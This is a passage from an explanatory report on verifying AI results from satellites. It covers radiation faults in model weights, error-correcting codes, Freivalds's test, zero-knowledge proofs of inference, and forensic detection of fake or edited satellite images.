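Rezabek and colleagues assume that the owner of the hardware will install it honestly. This is reasonable if the owner is independent of the satellite's operator, but their design allows one company to be both. Users would then have to trust the company they wanted to check, unless outside inspectors watched the installation and sealed the device, as Crosby and Brenning recommend.

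### Does orbit prevent physical attacks?

The paper argues that orbit "eliminates the threat vector entirely" for physical attacks. This is largely true of attacks that begin after launch. Rezabek and colleagues cite recent work in which researchers defeated TEEs by inserting a device between a processor and its memory, even though the memory was encrypted. Doing this to a satellite in orbit would require another spacecraft and a great deal of skill. Hardware in low orbit usually burns up in the atmosphere at the end of its mission, so nobody can recover old keys from it.

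Before launch, however, many people can reach the hardware. An attacker could insert the same sort of device during assembly and activate it by radio months later. Space Fabric is particularly vulnerable because the connection between its processor and its security chips is unencrypted. A hidden device on that connection could replace the detector's measurement on its way to the security chips, which would then sign the false value. Generating the keys in orbit would not prevent this, because the device does not need to steal a key. The paper accepts that the hardware needs full protection until launch, but it excludes hidden components from the attacks it considers.

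Many attacks on TEEs need no physical access. Rezabek and colleagues describe cases in which a hostile operating system worked out a TEE's secrets by watching which parts of memory the TEE used. They acknowledge that orbit offers no protection against such attacks, and they assume in their security argument that the TEE withstands them. This is a demanding assumption for a satellite that runs programs from several customers, as SpaceComputer intends its satellites to do.

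A customer using a reconfigurable chip might carry out something close to a physical attack from the ground. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who pays for access and uploads a custom circuit. The circuit could measure the chip's power use to learn about another customer's data, or draw enough power to disturb that customer's calculations. Li and colleagues therefore scan circuits for suspicious components before installing them.

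Even without an attacker, a particle in space can flip one bit in a key or program and have the same effect as a deliberate attempt to disrupt the chip. Rezabek and colleagues propose shielding, duplicate hardware and regular checkpoints, but their current prototype has only one computer with a TEE.

A hardware weakness can also become permanent after launch, because a satellite operator can send new software but can't replace a flawed processor as a data centre could. The security chips in Space Fabric sign mainly with elliptic-curve schemes, and nobody can reconfigure them after launch. The main processor could add a post-quantum signature in software, but it would have to keep the private key in its own memory, which is less secure than a dedicated chip.

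Later in the paper, Rezabek and colleagues more cautiously advise treating orbit as an additional protection for hardware that is already secure. Even then, users have to trust a chip that nobody can examine again. Mathematical proofs of a model's output are meant to remove the need for that trust.

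## How can anyone check that the AI computed its result correctly?

A satellite can load the right software and still return a wrong list of ships. Radiation may flip a bit in the processor while the model runs, or someone who controls the processor may replace the answer. Errors from radiation are random, so fairly simple checks on the satellite can catch most of them. But a dishonest operator can switch those checks off or fake their results, so a user who distrusts the operator needs evidence that does not depend on the operator's word.

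### What one flipped bit can do

Many models store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the power of 2) and 23 give the fraction. The computer adds 127 to the exponent before storing it. The weight 0.5 is 2 to the power of −1, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a particle flips the first bit of the exponent, it becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2 to the power of 127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by only about 0.00000006.

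A ship detector multiplies its weights by pixel values and adds up the results, so one enormous weight can dominate the sum. Simpler number formats, such as 8-bit integers, limit the damage from a flipped bit. If the integers run from −128 to 127 and 64 stands for 0.5, the worst single flip to that weight turns it into −64, or −0.5. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) describes an experiment that used electromagnetic pulses to inject faults into both 8-bit integer and 32-bit floating-point weights. In part of one 32-bit network, weights that had ranged from about −1 to 0.8 reached ±3 × 10^38, which cannot happen with 8-bit integers.

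*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical estimate of 5 × 10^-10 flips per bit per day in low Earth orbit. At that rate, a model with 25 million 32-bit weights, which occupies 800 million bits, would suffer a flip about every two and a half days. One bit in 32 is the top bit of an exponent, so a flip there would occur about every 80 days.

Most of the other flips do little harm. *Machine Learning in Space* (2024) reports 19,800 random flips, made one at a time in three networks for use on satellites, and most had a negligible effect on accuracy. However, the published results are averages over 50 trials, which can make a rare, severe loss of accuracy look like a slight one.

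### Beam tests of AI chips

Engineers can simulate years of radiation in orbit by aiming a proton beam at a chip. When Google did this to one of its Trillium AI processors, the chip gave about one undetected wrong result per 17 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) estimates that a chip behind the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminium would absorb about 150 rad a year in low orbit. At that rate, the chip would make about nine undetected errors a year, or roughly one in 3 million results if it produces one result every second.

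This is negligible compared with the mistakes a detector makes without any fault, such as the 17% of vessels missing from Goudemant and colleagues' lists. But a small satellite may carry less shielding, and an average rate does not measure how long a single fault can last.

Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, recorded a fault that persisted. They ran an image classifier on a board from the same chip family as the one Li and colleagues used. The classifier repeatedly received the same ten pictures, none of which showed a bird, in random order and in batches of 100. In one batch, it labelled the first 61 pictures correctly and the remaining 39 as "bird". A scheduled reload of the chip at the end of the batch cut the observation short.

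The program kept running throughout and produced an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds, as usual. The system log recorded nothing relevant, and the power readings were normal. A memory test had passed just before the batch, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. A satellite in this state could have sent wrong lists on schedule, each with a valid signature.

The beam also stopped the software seven times, which an operator would notice. The researchers found silent errors in two batches, but they kept the answers from only 62 of the 92 batches they started, so there may have been more. Memon and colleagues recommend checking the content of the answers as well as the health of the computer. A satellite could do this by processing a test image with a known answer after every ten real images. That would have exposed the "bird" fault within about ten images and added 10% to the work, though it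 would miss an error that affected only one image.

### Protecting the memory and the processor

Radiation-hardened chips are expensive and several generations behind ordinary ones, as *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) notes. Many designers therefore use ordinary chips and try to detect or correct the errors that radiation causes.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that show which bit has flipped. Suppose four bits form a square, with 1 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row. The memory also records whether each row and column contains an odd or even number of 1s. If the bottom right bit flips to 0, the bottom row and right column no longer match their records. Only that bit is in both, so the memory flips it back. Practical codes use proportionally fewer extra bits, typically eight for every 64.

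A second flip in the same group can prevent correction, so the computer should regularly "scrub" the whole memory by reading, correcting and rewriting it. In Memon and colleagues' test, one small memory corrected the data each time the processor read it but left the stored copy wrong, and the same address appeared in error reports from nine batches. The board's main memory, which held the model's weights, had no error correction.

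These codes do not protect the arithmetic. With triple redundancy, three copies of a circuit do the same calculation and the chip uses the majority result. Two copies need less circuitry, but a disagreement between them doesn't show which is right, so the chip has to repeat the step.

Tedeschi and colleagues combine these methods in a design for a satellite AI chip. The chip has three copies of its small control circuit, because a fault there can make it skip part of a calculation without stopping. The much larger calculating circuits can work as two copies that check each other. One copy runs slightly later, so a single particle is unlikely to cause the same error in both.

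*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) simulated 100,000 faults for each test. Protection reduced the share of faults that produced a wrong result from 6.5–7.6% to 0.20–0.25%. Simulation let the researchers follow each fault through the design. A beam test is more realistic but shows little of what happens inside the chip, according to the paper.

The duplicate calculation cuts the chip's throughput by 48%, so operators can turn it off. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest reserving it for critical jobs such as avoiding collisions, and tolerating occasional errors in image analysis. Tolerating those errors makes sense if the images also reach the ground, but the slower mode may be worthwhile for a satellite that sends only a list of ships.

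### Running the model twice

Software can also provide redundancy by running the model twice on the same computer. Comparing the two results catches a brief disturbance in the processor, but it misses a flipped bit in the stored weights because both runs use the same faulty weights. Comparing results with a second computer that has its own copy of the model catches that error too.

Users on the ground can rerun the model if they have the image and the weights. This is the most convincing check on a dishonest operator because users don't have to rely on anyone else's computer. If the operator wants to keep the weights secret, an independent laboratory could hold a copy and rerun the model.

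Two computers may run the same calculation correctly and still get different results, because rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down to 100,000,000. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. AI processors split long sums into parts and add them in different orders, and they may also round at different steps.

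The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the output when a score is close to a threshold. Suppose a detector lists every object that scores above 0.5. A faint ship might score 0.5000001 on the satellite and 0.4999999 on the ground. Only the satellite's list would then include the ship, so the two lists would have different hashes.

The user can compare the scores instead of the hashes and accept small differences. But a dishonest operator can exploit this tolerance to leave out a ship that scored just above the threshold. Integers are safer because they add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space reserved for it. A model with integer weights and fixed rounding rules should give identical results on every machine.

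### Checksums in matrix multiplication

Running the whole model twice doubles the work. Most of that work is matrix multiplication, which a computer can check with much less work than repeating it. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices, the computer takes each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies their numbers in pairs, and adds up the products.

Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes a check on the column totals.

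- The computer adds up the columns of A, which gives (4, 6).
- It multiplies this single row by B. The results are 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.
- It adds up the columns of the product. The totals are also 62 and 72, so the product passes.

If a flipped bit turns 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72. A similar check shows that the second row is also 8 too high, so the error must be where that row and column cross. The computer can subtract 8 there to correct it.

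Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, and the two checks take about 2 million. The checks also fetch more data from memory, which can slow down a large model. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the totals differ slightly even without a fault, so engineers flag only differences above a threshold. *V-ABFT* (2026) proposes a threshold meant to catch bit flips in the exponent and ignore small changes in the fraction.

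### Freivalds's test

Checksums of this kind offer little protection against someone who knows how they work. A forger could add 5 to two entries of the product and subtract 5 from the other two, giving the rows (24, 17) and (38, 55), and every row and column would still have the right total.

In 1977, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a test for matrix products that a forger cannot prepare for, because the user randomly chooses which columns of the product to add up only after the product is fixed.

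- The user tosses a coin for each column. Suppose the result is 1 for the first column and 0 for the second.
- Multiplying B by (1, 0) gives (5, 7). Multiplying A by that gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43.
- Multiplying the claimed product by (1, 0) gives 24 and 38. These do not match, so the product is false.

Choosing only the second column also exposes the forgery. Choosing both columns or neither does not, so this false product passes half the time.

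A false product passes this check at most half the time. If a row contains a wrong entry and the coins for all the other columns stay the same, changing the coin for that entry's column either adds the entry's error to the row's total or removes it. The total can't be right in both cases, so at least one of the coin's two outcomes reveals the false product.

After 20 rounds with fresh coin flips, the chance of missing a false product is at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. For the matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each round takes about 3 million multiplications, so 20 rounds take about 60 million, or 6% of the work of recomputing the product. The user can also replace the coin flips with whole numbers chosen at random from a billion possibilities, so that a single round has at most a one in a billion chance of missing a false product.

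The test requires both matrices and their product for every layer of the network. These can take up far more space than the original image, so the test does not help a user who receives only a list of ships. It could be more useful on a satellite whose trusted code, like VECODI's, cannot supervise a separate AI chip. The main processor could use Freivalds's test to check the chip's multiplications and do the remaining, much smaller steps itself. The user would still have to trust the main processor.

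### How a proof of inference works

A proof of inference lets a user check a result without the image, the intermediate values or a trusted processor. The process would take five steps for a satellite.

- The operator commits to the model by publishing a hash of its weights.
- A device beside the sensor signs a hash of the image.
- Software turns the network into arithmetic constraints, which are equations that hold only if every step of the calculation is correct.
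- The satellite runs the model, records the intermediate values and computes a short proof that they satisfy all the equations.
- The user checks the proof against the list of ships and the two hashes.

Suppose an artificial neuron receives pixel values 3 and 2 and has weights 4 and −7. The constraints require that the first product equals 3 × 4, the second equals 2 × −7, and their sum is −2. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, a step that is hard to express using only addition and multiplication. Proof systems handle it with a table of permitted input and output pairs, as Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) explain in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. The only pair in the table with input −2 is (−2, 0), so the neuron's output must be 0.

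A real network produces millions of such equations, but the user does not have to check them one by one. The prover (here, the satellite) encodes the recorded values as a polynomial, a formula like 2x² + 3x + 1 but with far more terms. Two different polynomials whose highest power is one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the user tests one point chosen at random from 2^61 − 1 possible points, the chance that a false polynomial gives the right value is less than one in 2 trillion.

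The prover must commit to the polynomial before learning which point the user will test. A satellite is out of contact most of the time, so it cannot wait for the user to choose. Instead, it can hash its commitment and use the result as the point. Changing the polynomial changes the hash and therefore the point, so the satellite cannot easily prepare a false polynomial that passes.

Many of these proofs are also "zero-knowledge", meaning they reveal nothing about the hidden data except that the claim is true. An operator could keep both the image and the weights secret.

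The proof has to cover the hashes as well as the network. Otherwise, an operator could prove that the model correctly processed some other image. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) calls for proofs that link efficiently in this way, and reports finding no complete chain from training data to final output. Linking adds computation. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) reports that hashing the weights inside a proof took about as much computation as proving the inference itself, even with Poseidon, a hash function designed for use in such proofs. Crosby and Brenning's signing device uses SHA-3, which is much harder to express as constraints, so a device meant to support proofs should also sign a Poseidon hash.

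### From SafetyNets to GPT-2 on a laptop

SafetyNets (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) was the first system to prove that a deep neural network's output was computed correctly. It uses the sum-check protocol, which lets a user verify a long sum without adding up all its terms. Suppose a prover claims that 2 + x + 3y + 3xy, added up over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1, gives 19.

- The prover adds up the cases for y and sends what remains, 7 + 5x. The user puts in 0 and 1 and gets 7 + 12 = 19, as claimed.
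- The user picks a random value for x, say 4, which gives 27. The prover now has to show that the original formula with x = 4 adds up to 27.
- The prover sends 6 + 15y. The user puts in 0 and 1 and gets 6 + 21 = 27.
- The user picks a random value for y, say 10, which gives 156, and then puts x = 4 and y = 10 into the original formula. This also gives 156, so the user accepts the claim.

A prover who claimed 20 would have to send a false formula in the first step, then another to support it, and would almost certainly fail the final comparison. A sum of a million terms takes only about 20 rounds. SafetyNets applies this procedure one layer at a time, starting from the output, until the user has a single claim about the input to check.

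Proving that the result was correct added only about 5% to the time it took to run a speech recognition network with roughly 12 million weights. The user could check the proof 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, and the chance of missing an error was below one in a billion. But the user needed the input and the weights and had to exchange messages with the prover. The method also worked only for networks that square their values, while most networks set negative values to zero instead.

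Later systems removed these restrictions but required much more computation. zkCNN proved the output of VGG-16, an image classifier, in 88 seconds, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). That version of VGG-16 had 15 million weights and handled only very small pictures. Kang and colleagues were the first to prove the outputs of networks that recognize everyday photographs, using a cloud server with 128 virtual processors and about 1 TB of memory. Each proof for their most accurate network took 41 minutes per picture.

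Much of the recent work concerns language models, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has become a common test. *NanoZK* (2026) compares several systems on models of about that size. In *Jolt Atlas*, Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) used a laptop to prove that GPT-2's output was computed correctly. The developers measured their own systems on different machines, so the table is reliable only for orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank the systems.

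| System | Network | Time to prove | Proof size | Hardware | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets | Speech recognition | 5% on top of running it | Under 8 KB exchanged | Laptop processor | Ghodsi and colleagues |
| Kang's system | MobileNet v2, 96 × 96 pixels | 163 s | 6.5 KB | Large cloud server | Kang and colleagues |
| Kang's system | MobileNet v2, 192 × 192 pixels | 2,458 s | 6.0 KB | Large cloud server | Kang and colleagues |
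| ZKML | GPT-2 size | 67 min | 7.8 KB | 32-thread processor | *NanoZK* |
| zkLLM | GPT-2 size | 15.8 s | 126 KB | A100 graphics processor | *NanoZK* |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 size | 21.8 s | 101 KB | 32-thread processor | *NanoZK* |
| Jolt Atlas | GPT-2 | 38 s | – | Laptop with 16 GB of memory | Benno and colleagues |

Image networks have benefited too. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that the newer system zkPyTorch takes 2.2 seconds per picture for the image network VGG-16, but 150 seconds per word or word fragment for Llama-3, a language model with 8 billion weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents a design for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, that merges many small proofs into one of constant size. *Beyond Training* (2026) still rates the method as needing research and development for the largest commercial models, and none of the four vendors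 it reviewed offered it.

Some of the speed comes from approximations. Jolt Atlas shrinks its tables by dividing the inputs to certain functions by 4. Benno and colleagues report output differences of up to 55 units on a 128-unit scale and call this acceptable for most tasks. Such a difference could change which ships a ship detector lists. The user should therefore ask for test results from the exact version of the model that the proof covers, not the version the operator trained.

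### Could a satellite make the proof?

Running a small model takes very little power. In simulation, Tedeschi and colleagues' chip took 2.9 milliseconds to process a 96-by-96-pixel image with a version of MobileNet. At about 0.2 watts, it used less than a thousandth of a joule.

Kang and colleagues' server took 163 seconds to prove the result of a similar network. If it drew 500 watts, the proof used about 80,000 joules, roughly 100 million times as much. A satellite with 10 watts to spare would need more than two hours to collect that energy. The 100-million-fold ratio exaggerates how much more energy proving takes, because it compares a specialized chip with a general-purpose server running software from 2022.

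The figures for Jolt Atlas are more encouraging. A laptop drawing 30 watts for 38 seconds uses about 1,100 joules, which the same satellite could supply in two minutes. Energy alone therefore no longer rules out a proof for one small input. But an average scene in Goudemant and colleagues' study has 327 tiles, and supplying the energy for proofs of all of them would take the satellite about 11 hours, or nearly seven orbits. A real tile could take much longer because it contains far more data than the test images.

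Memory is another obstacle. The prover must track the intermediate values, and its memory use grows with the size of the calculation, as *zkComposer* (2026) points out. Jolt Atlas reduces memory use by working through the data in several passes, but its list of supported operations does not include convolution, the basic step in most image detectors.

Many of these proofs, including those of Jolt Atlas, also rely on mathematics that a quantum computer could break, so a proof kept for decades would have the same weakness as an old RSA signature. For now, a small satellite can produce a signed record from a TEE, as in VECODI, with far less computation than a proof requires.

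### Can someone make it on the ground instead?

Computers on the ground have enough power and memory to make the proof, but they need the image. Once the satellite has deleted it, no proof is possible. If the satellite sends the image down, a user who is allowed to see it and has the model's weights can rerun the model instead.

A proof made on the ground is useful when the customer is not allowed to see the image or the weights. For example, a company could download a signed image of a port, run a secret detector on it and sell only the ship count. The proof would show that the count came from that image and that detector. The company would need proofs only for disputed results or for a random sample. Kang and colleagues estimated that 366 proofs for their smallest network would cost about $61.

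A satellite can also commit to its calculation in orbit and reveal parts of it later. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which the prover puts all the intermediate values into a Merkle tree. When a user challenges a result, the prover reveals the values along a path through the network, and the user checks them against the root of the tree. Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM.

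The evidence is weaker than a full proof because it shows only part of the calculation. It also relies on the assumption that cheating noticeably changes the computed values. The evidence can be large, too. For Llama-2-7B, the revealed values and weights came to about 3.4 MB, compared with 4.7 MB for an image tile, though a small ship detector would need less.

To use this scheme, a satellite would have to either store the intermediate values until the deadline for challenges had passed or, to save space, keep only the image and run the model again if a challenge arrived. The second option would work only if both runs gave exactly the same values, so the model should use integers.

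## Can a detector recognise a fake or edited satellite image?

Signatures, attestation and proofs of inference only help if somebody set them up before the tampering. Most satellite pictures that reach journalists and analysts have no such protection. They may be screenshots from social media, for example, or come from an archive that predates signing. The picture itself may then be the only evidence, and examining it for signs of forgery is called image forensics. A forensic detector is usually a trained model that scores how likely each image is to be fake. Some also mark suspicious regions.

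### How forgers make a fake

The simplest forgery, copy-move, copies part of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. Someone could hide a ship this way by covering it with a patch of nearby water. Splicing pastes in material from a different image, and its scale has to match the rest of the picture. A car 4.5 metres long is 15 pixels long in an image with 30 cm pixels but 9 in an image with 50 cm pixels.

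In inpainting, the forger marks a region and a generative model fills it. For *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (2026), Arndt, Varshney and colleagues used RSPaint, a model that works poorly unless the marked region covers 15% to 30% of the picture. So to add a single aircraft to a large scene, they cut out a small area, let the model fill the marked part and pasted the result back.

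Other models generate the whole scene. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the first improves until the second can no longer tell them apart. Diffusion models, which are newer, start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text description or a map.

Forgers often start with a genuine picture. During the US war with Iran, a post on X showed "before and after" images of an American radar in Qatar, supposedly destroyed by a drone. A DW fact check found that the "before" image was a February 2025 Google Earth picture of a naval base in Bahrain, with every vehicle in the same position. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape. Iran had attacked that base, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, so viewers could not dismiss the fake as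 implausible.

### Traces in the pixels

*An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (Abady, Cannas and colleagues, 2022) explains that most forensic methods look for the marks each processing step leaves in an image. If the marks in one region differ from those in the rest, somebody may have pasted that region in.

Sensors and their processing leave characteristic noise in images. One detector in the overview estimates which satellite took each small patch of a black-and-white image and flags patches that do not match the others. It can detect a ship pasted from another company's image, but not one copied from elsewhere in the same image.

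Frequency patterns are another clue. Gradual changes in brightness are low frequencies, and sharp edges and fine textures are high frequencies. GANs tend to reproduce the low frequencies well and the high ones badly. Some detectors examine only the frequencies, while *SFNet* (2025) combines them with features of the visible picture.

JPEG compression leaves a mark because it rounds the numbers that describe an image to multiples of a fixed step. For example, a vendor might save an image with a step of 5, and a forger might later edit it and save it with a step of 3.

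- After the first save, the background contains only 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.
- The second save rounds these to 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. The values 3, 12, 18 and 27 never occur.
- A ship pasted from an uncompressed image has gone through only the second save, so it can contain all the multiples of 3, including the four missing from the background.

An analyst can check shadows with simple geometry. If the stated time and place put the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 20-metre building on flat ground should cast a shadow about 35 metres long. A 20-metre shadow would mean the sun was at 45 degrees, so either the building or the stated time is false. Abady and colleagues noted in 2022 that detectors had not yet used such metadata. People sometimes use it. Channels TV, for example, reported that one fake from the Iran war contained meaningless coordinates. But a careful forger can copy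 real coordinates, and a screenshot usually has no metadata.

### Why methods for photographs transfer poorly

A phone camera records the whole picture at once on a grid of cells, and small differences between the cells form a fixed pattern that can identify the camera. Many satellites instead sweep a line of cells across the ground and join the resulting strips. Calibration and map projection then weaken the pattern that a detector would use to identify the camera.

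Satellite image files also differ from ordinary photographs. Sentinel-2 records 13 bands, with pixels of 10, 20 or 60 metres, and many satellite images store 10 to 16 bits per value. Detectors designed for photographs take three colours at 8 bits each, so they ignore most of the data. The extra bands could help an investigator. Healthy plants reflect near-infrared light strongly, for example, so a lawn added to an image should also be bright in the near-infrared band. In 2022, most generators produced each band separately, without matching it to the others.

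Horváth, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulation Detection in Satellite Images Using Deep Belief Networks*, took two detection methods designed for photographs and tested them on satellite images with pasted objects. They measured the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine image, so 50% is no better than guessing. A method based on camera fingerprints scored between 47% and 57% for every size of object. The other method did no better than guessing on objects 16 or 32 pixels wide but reached 86% on objects 256 pixels wide. The paper's claim that most such methods fail on satellite images therefore holds for small forgeries but is too sweeping for large ones.

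### Detectors that have never seen a fake

Horváth and colleagues' own detector looks for anomalies. It trains only on genuine images, so nobody has to predict what a forger will do.

- The software cuts each image into overlapping squares of 64 by 64 pixels.
- A neural network compresses each square into a smaller set of numbers and tries to rebuild it.
- Because the network has practised only on genuine squares, it should rebuild those well and forged ones badly.
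- The software maps the errors. A bright spot on the map suggests a pasted object.

The detector scored 58% on the smallest objects and 90% on the largest. It was better than the photographic methods at every size, but only slightly better than the second of them on large objects. The test was also unrealistic, because even the smallest drone would be about 160 metres across. The researchers had pasted clouds, smoke, planes and drones into Sentinel images of Slovenia, whose colour bands have 10-metre pixels.

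Training on examples of forgery can produce much better scores. Abady and colleagues list two detectors tested on the same collection of forged Landsat images. An anomaly detector from 2018 scored 90%, while a 2019 detector trained on forgeries scored 100% and was also far better at finding the altered pixels. But the forgeries it trained on resembled those in the test, and it would not have that advantage against a new forger. Another detector in their overview, trained to find GAN-made regions, fell from 92% to 67% when tested on a different dataset.

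### Deep fake geography

In 2021, *Deep fake geography?* by Bo Zhao and colleagues drew attention to wholly generated scenes and introduced the first public dataset of fake satellite images. They trained a GAN to learn the look of one city and apply it to the street map of another. One fake has the streets of Tacoma, in the US state of Washington, but the buildings and colours of Beijing. The dataset contains 4,032 such fakes and 4,032 genuine images from Google Earth, each 256 pixels square.

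Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from 26 measurements of colour, texture and frequency. Abady and colleagues give its F1 score as 95%, but Fezza, Ouis and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Pre-Trained CNN Models for Geographic Fake Image Detection*, report 85% with all the measurements combined. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are fake with the share of fakes caught. A score of 85% is less impressive than it looks, because calling every image fake would score 67% on a dataset that is half fake.

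Fezza and colleagues retrained four standard image-recognition networks on the same dataset, and the best, ResNet-50, scored 99%. Compressing the test images as JPEGs barely affected ResNet-50, but adding the mildest of three levels of random noise cut its score to 80%. The older detector fell to 52%, less than it would have scored by labelling every image fake. Noise hides the fine detail where GANs make mistakes, and anyone can add it with an image editor.

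### The datasets of 2026

The benchmark by Arndt, Varshney and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States was designed for quality rather than size, with 30 genuine images and 30 fakes made from high-resolution commercial satellite pictures. Ten fakes have a random rectangle pasted in, ten have a carefully placed object such as a helipad or swimming pool, and ten have a region filled by RSPaint. Each fake comes with a mask showing which pixels changed and details of how the satellite took the original.

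The benchmark paper reports no detector scores. The collection has only ten fakes of each type, so one image would change that type's detection rate by 10 percentage points. This makes the collection better for studying individual failures than for ranking detectors.

*GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, larger dataset from the same laboratory. It has 18,410 images, with genuine ones from six collections and wholly generated ones from eight models. A detector trains on fakes from five of the models and genuine images from three of the collections. The tests first introduce fakes from the other three models, then genuine images from the other three collections. This is closer to real use, because an analyst rarely knows which model a forger used.

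The table shows how five detectors performed after training on GDD. A false alarm is a genuine image that the detector calls fake.

| Detector | Fakes caught, familiar generators | Fakes caught, new generators | False alarms, familiar collections | False alarms, new collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 1% | 18% |
| Co-SPY | 100% | 83% | 10% | 46% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 1% | 7% |
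| SimLBR | 95% | 78% | 7% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 75% | 72% | 45% | 32% |

The averages for new generators combine very different detection rates. DINOv3-sup detected 324 of 333 fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5, many of which had obvious faults such as symmetrical layouts and grids of tiny buildings. It detected only 101 of 333 from RSPaint, which changes part of a real image. Forgers made the Bahrain fake the same way, so the lower rate may be a better estimate for fakes of this kind.

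False alarms were most common on pictures with clouds, low contrast or few features. Increasing the contrast reduced AIDE's false alarms on one collection from 100 to 81 but raised DINOv3-sup's from 40 to 44, so no single correction suits every detector.

More training images do not necessarily help. An older dataset, RSFAKE-1M, has a million images, but its genuine ones all come from one collection. After training on RSFAKE-1M, AIDE scored 98% on that dataset but only 68% on GDD. Across all five detectors, training on GDD gave better results on unfamiliar datasets than training on RSFAKE-1M, although GDD is only about 2% of the size.

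Finding small edits is a separate task, for which GDD has 2,410 altered images. The program TruFor tries to mark the changed pixels, and a score of 1 means its marks match the true mask exactly. After training on FLDCF, an older dataset, it scored 0.95 on FLDCF but 0.27 on GDD. Training on GDD raised its GDD score to 0.80. Copied objects remained among the hardest edits to find, which matters if someone has covered a ship with a copied patch of water. GDD also doesn't test TruFor on unfamiliar kinds of editing, and all its inpainting comes from RSPaint.

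### Why most alarms can be false

In many of these tests, half the images are fake. A company that screens its whole archive would expect a much smaller share of fakes, so a larger share of its alarms would be false. Suppose it screens 100,000 images, of which 1 in 1,000 is fake, with a detector that catches 95% of fakes but also flags 5% of genuine images. The detector would flag about 95 fakes and 4,995 genuine images.

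- The archive contains 100 fakes and 99,900 genuine images.
- The detector flags 95 of the fakes and misses 5.
- It also flags 5% of the genuine images, which is 4,995.
- Of the 5,090 alarms, only 95 are right, or 1.9%.

An analyst would have to examine more than 50 flagged images to find one fake. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. None of the detectors in the table comes close to that on new collections. On new generators and collections, DINOv3-sup detects 72% of fakes with a 7% false alarm rate, so only about 1% of its alarms would be right.

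A second detector with the same error rates could check the flagged images. If its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would also flag 90 fakes and 250 genuine images, so about 27% of the images flagged by both would be fake. But Arndt and colleagues found that low-contrast images caused errors in several detectors, so a second detector would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

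The same detector is much more useful on images that are already suspicious. If half the dramatic war pictures from anonymous accounts are fake, 1,000 of them should produce 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of the alarms would be right. An analyst therefore needs a rough idea of how common fakes are among the images being checked before deciding how much to trust an alarm.

### Google Earth's one-day image generator

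Fakes become more common as they become easier to make. On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, which investigators use to check whether pictures from elsewhere are real. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Google product manager Horowitz (2026) announced that users could zoom in on a place, press "create image" and describe what they wanted to see. The examples included Pompeii before the eruption and a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo. According to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, the tool started from the current map view, so a fake could begin with the real surroundings.

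Researchers and journalists quickly tried riskier requests. The news agency AFP generated images of an explosion in Paris and a nuclear site in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda placed a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart.

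In NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat acknowledged that fake satellite images already existed but expected a one-click tool to make them spread. Godin also warned that governments would find it easier to dismiss real images as fake. The researcher Henk van Ess objected that people would now make fakes inside the tool they used to check pictures.

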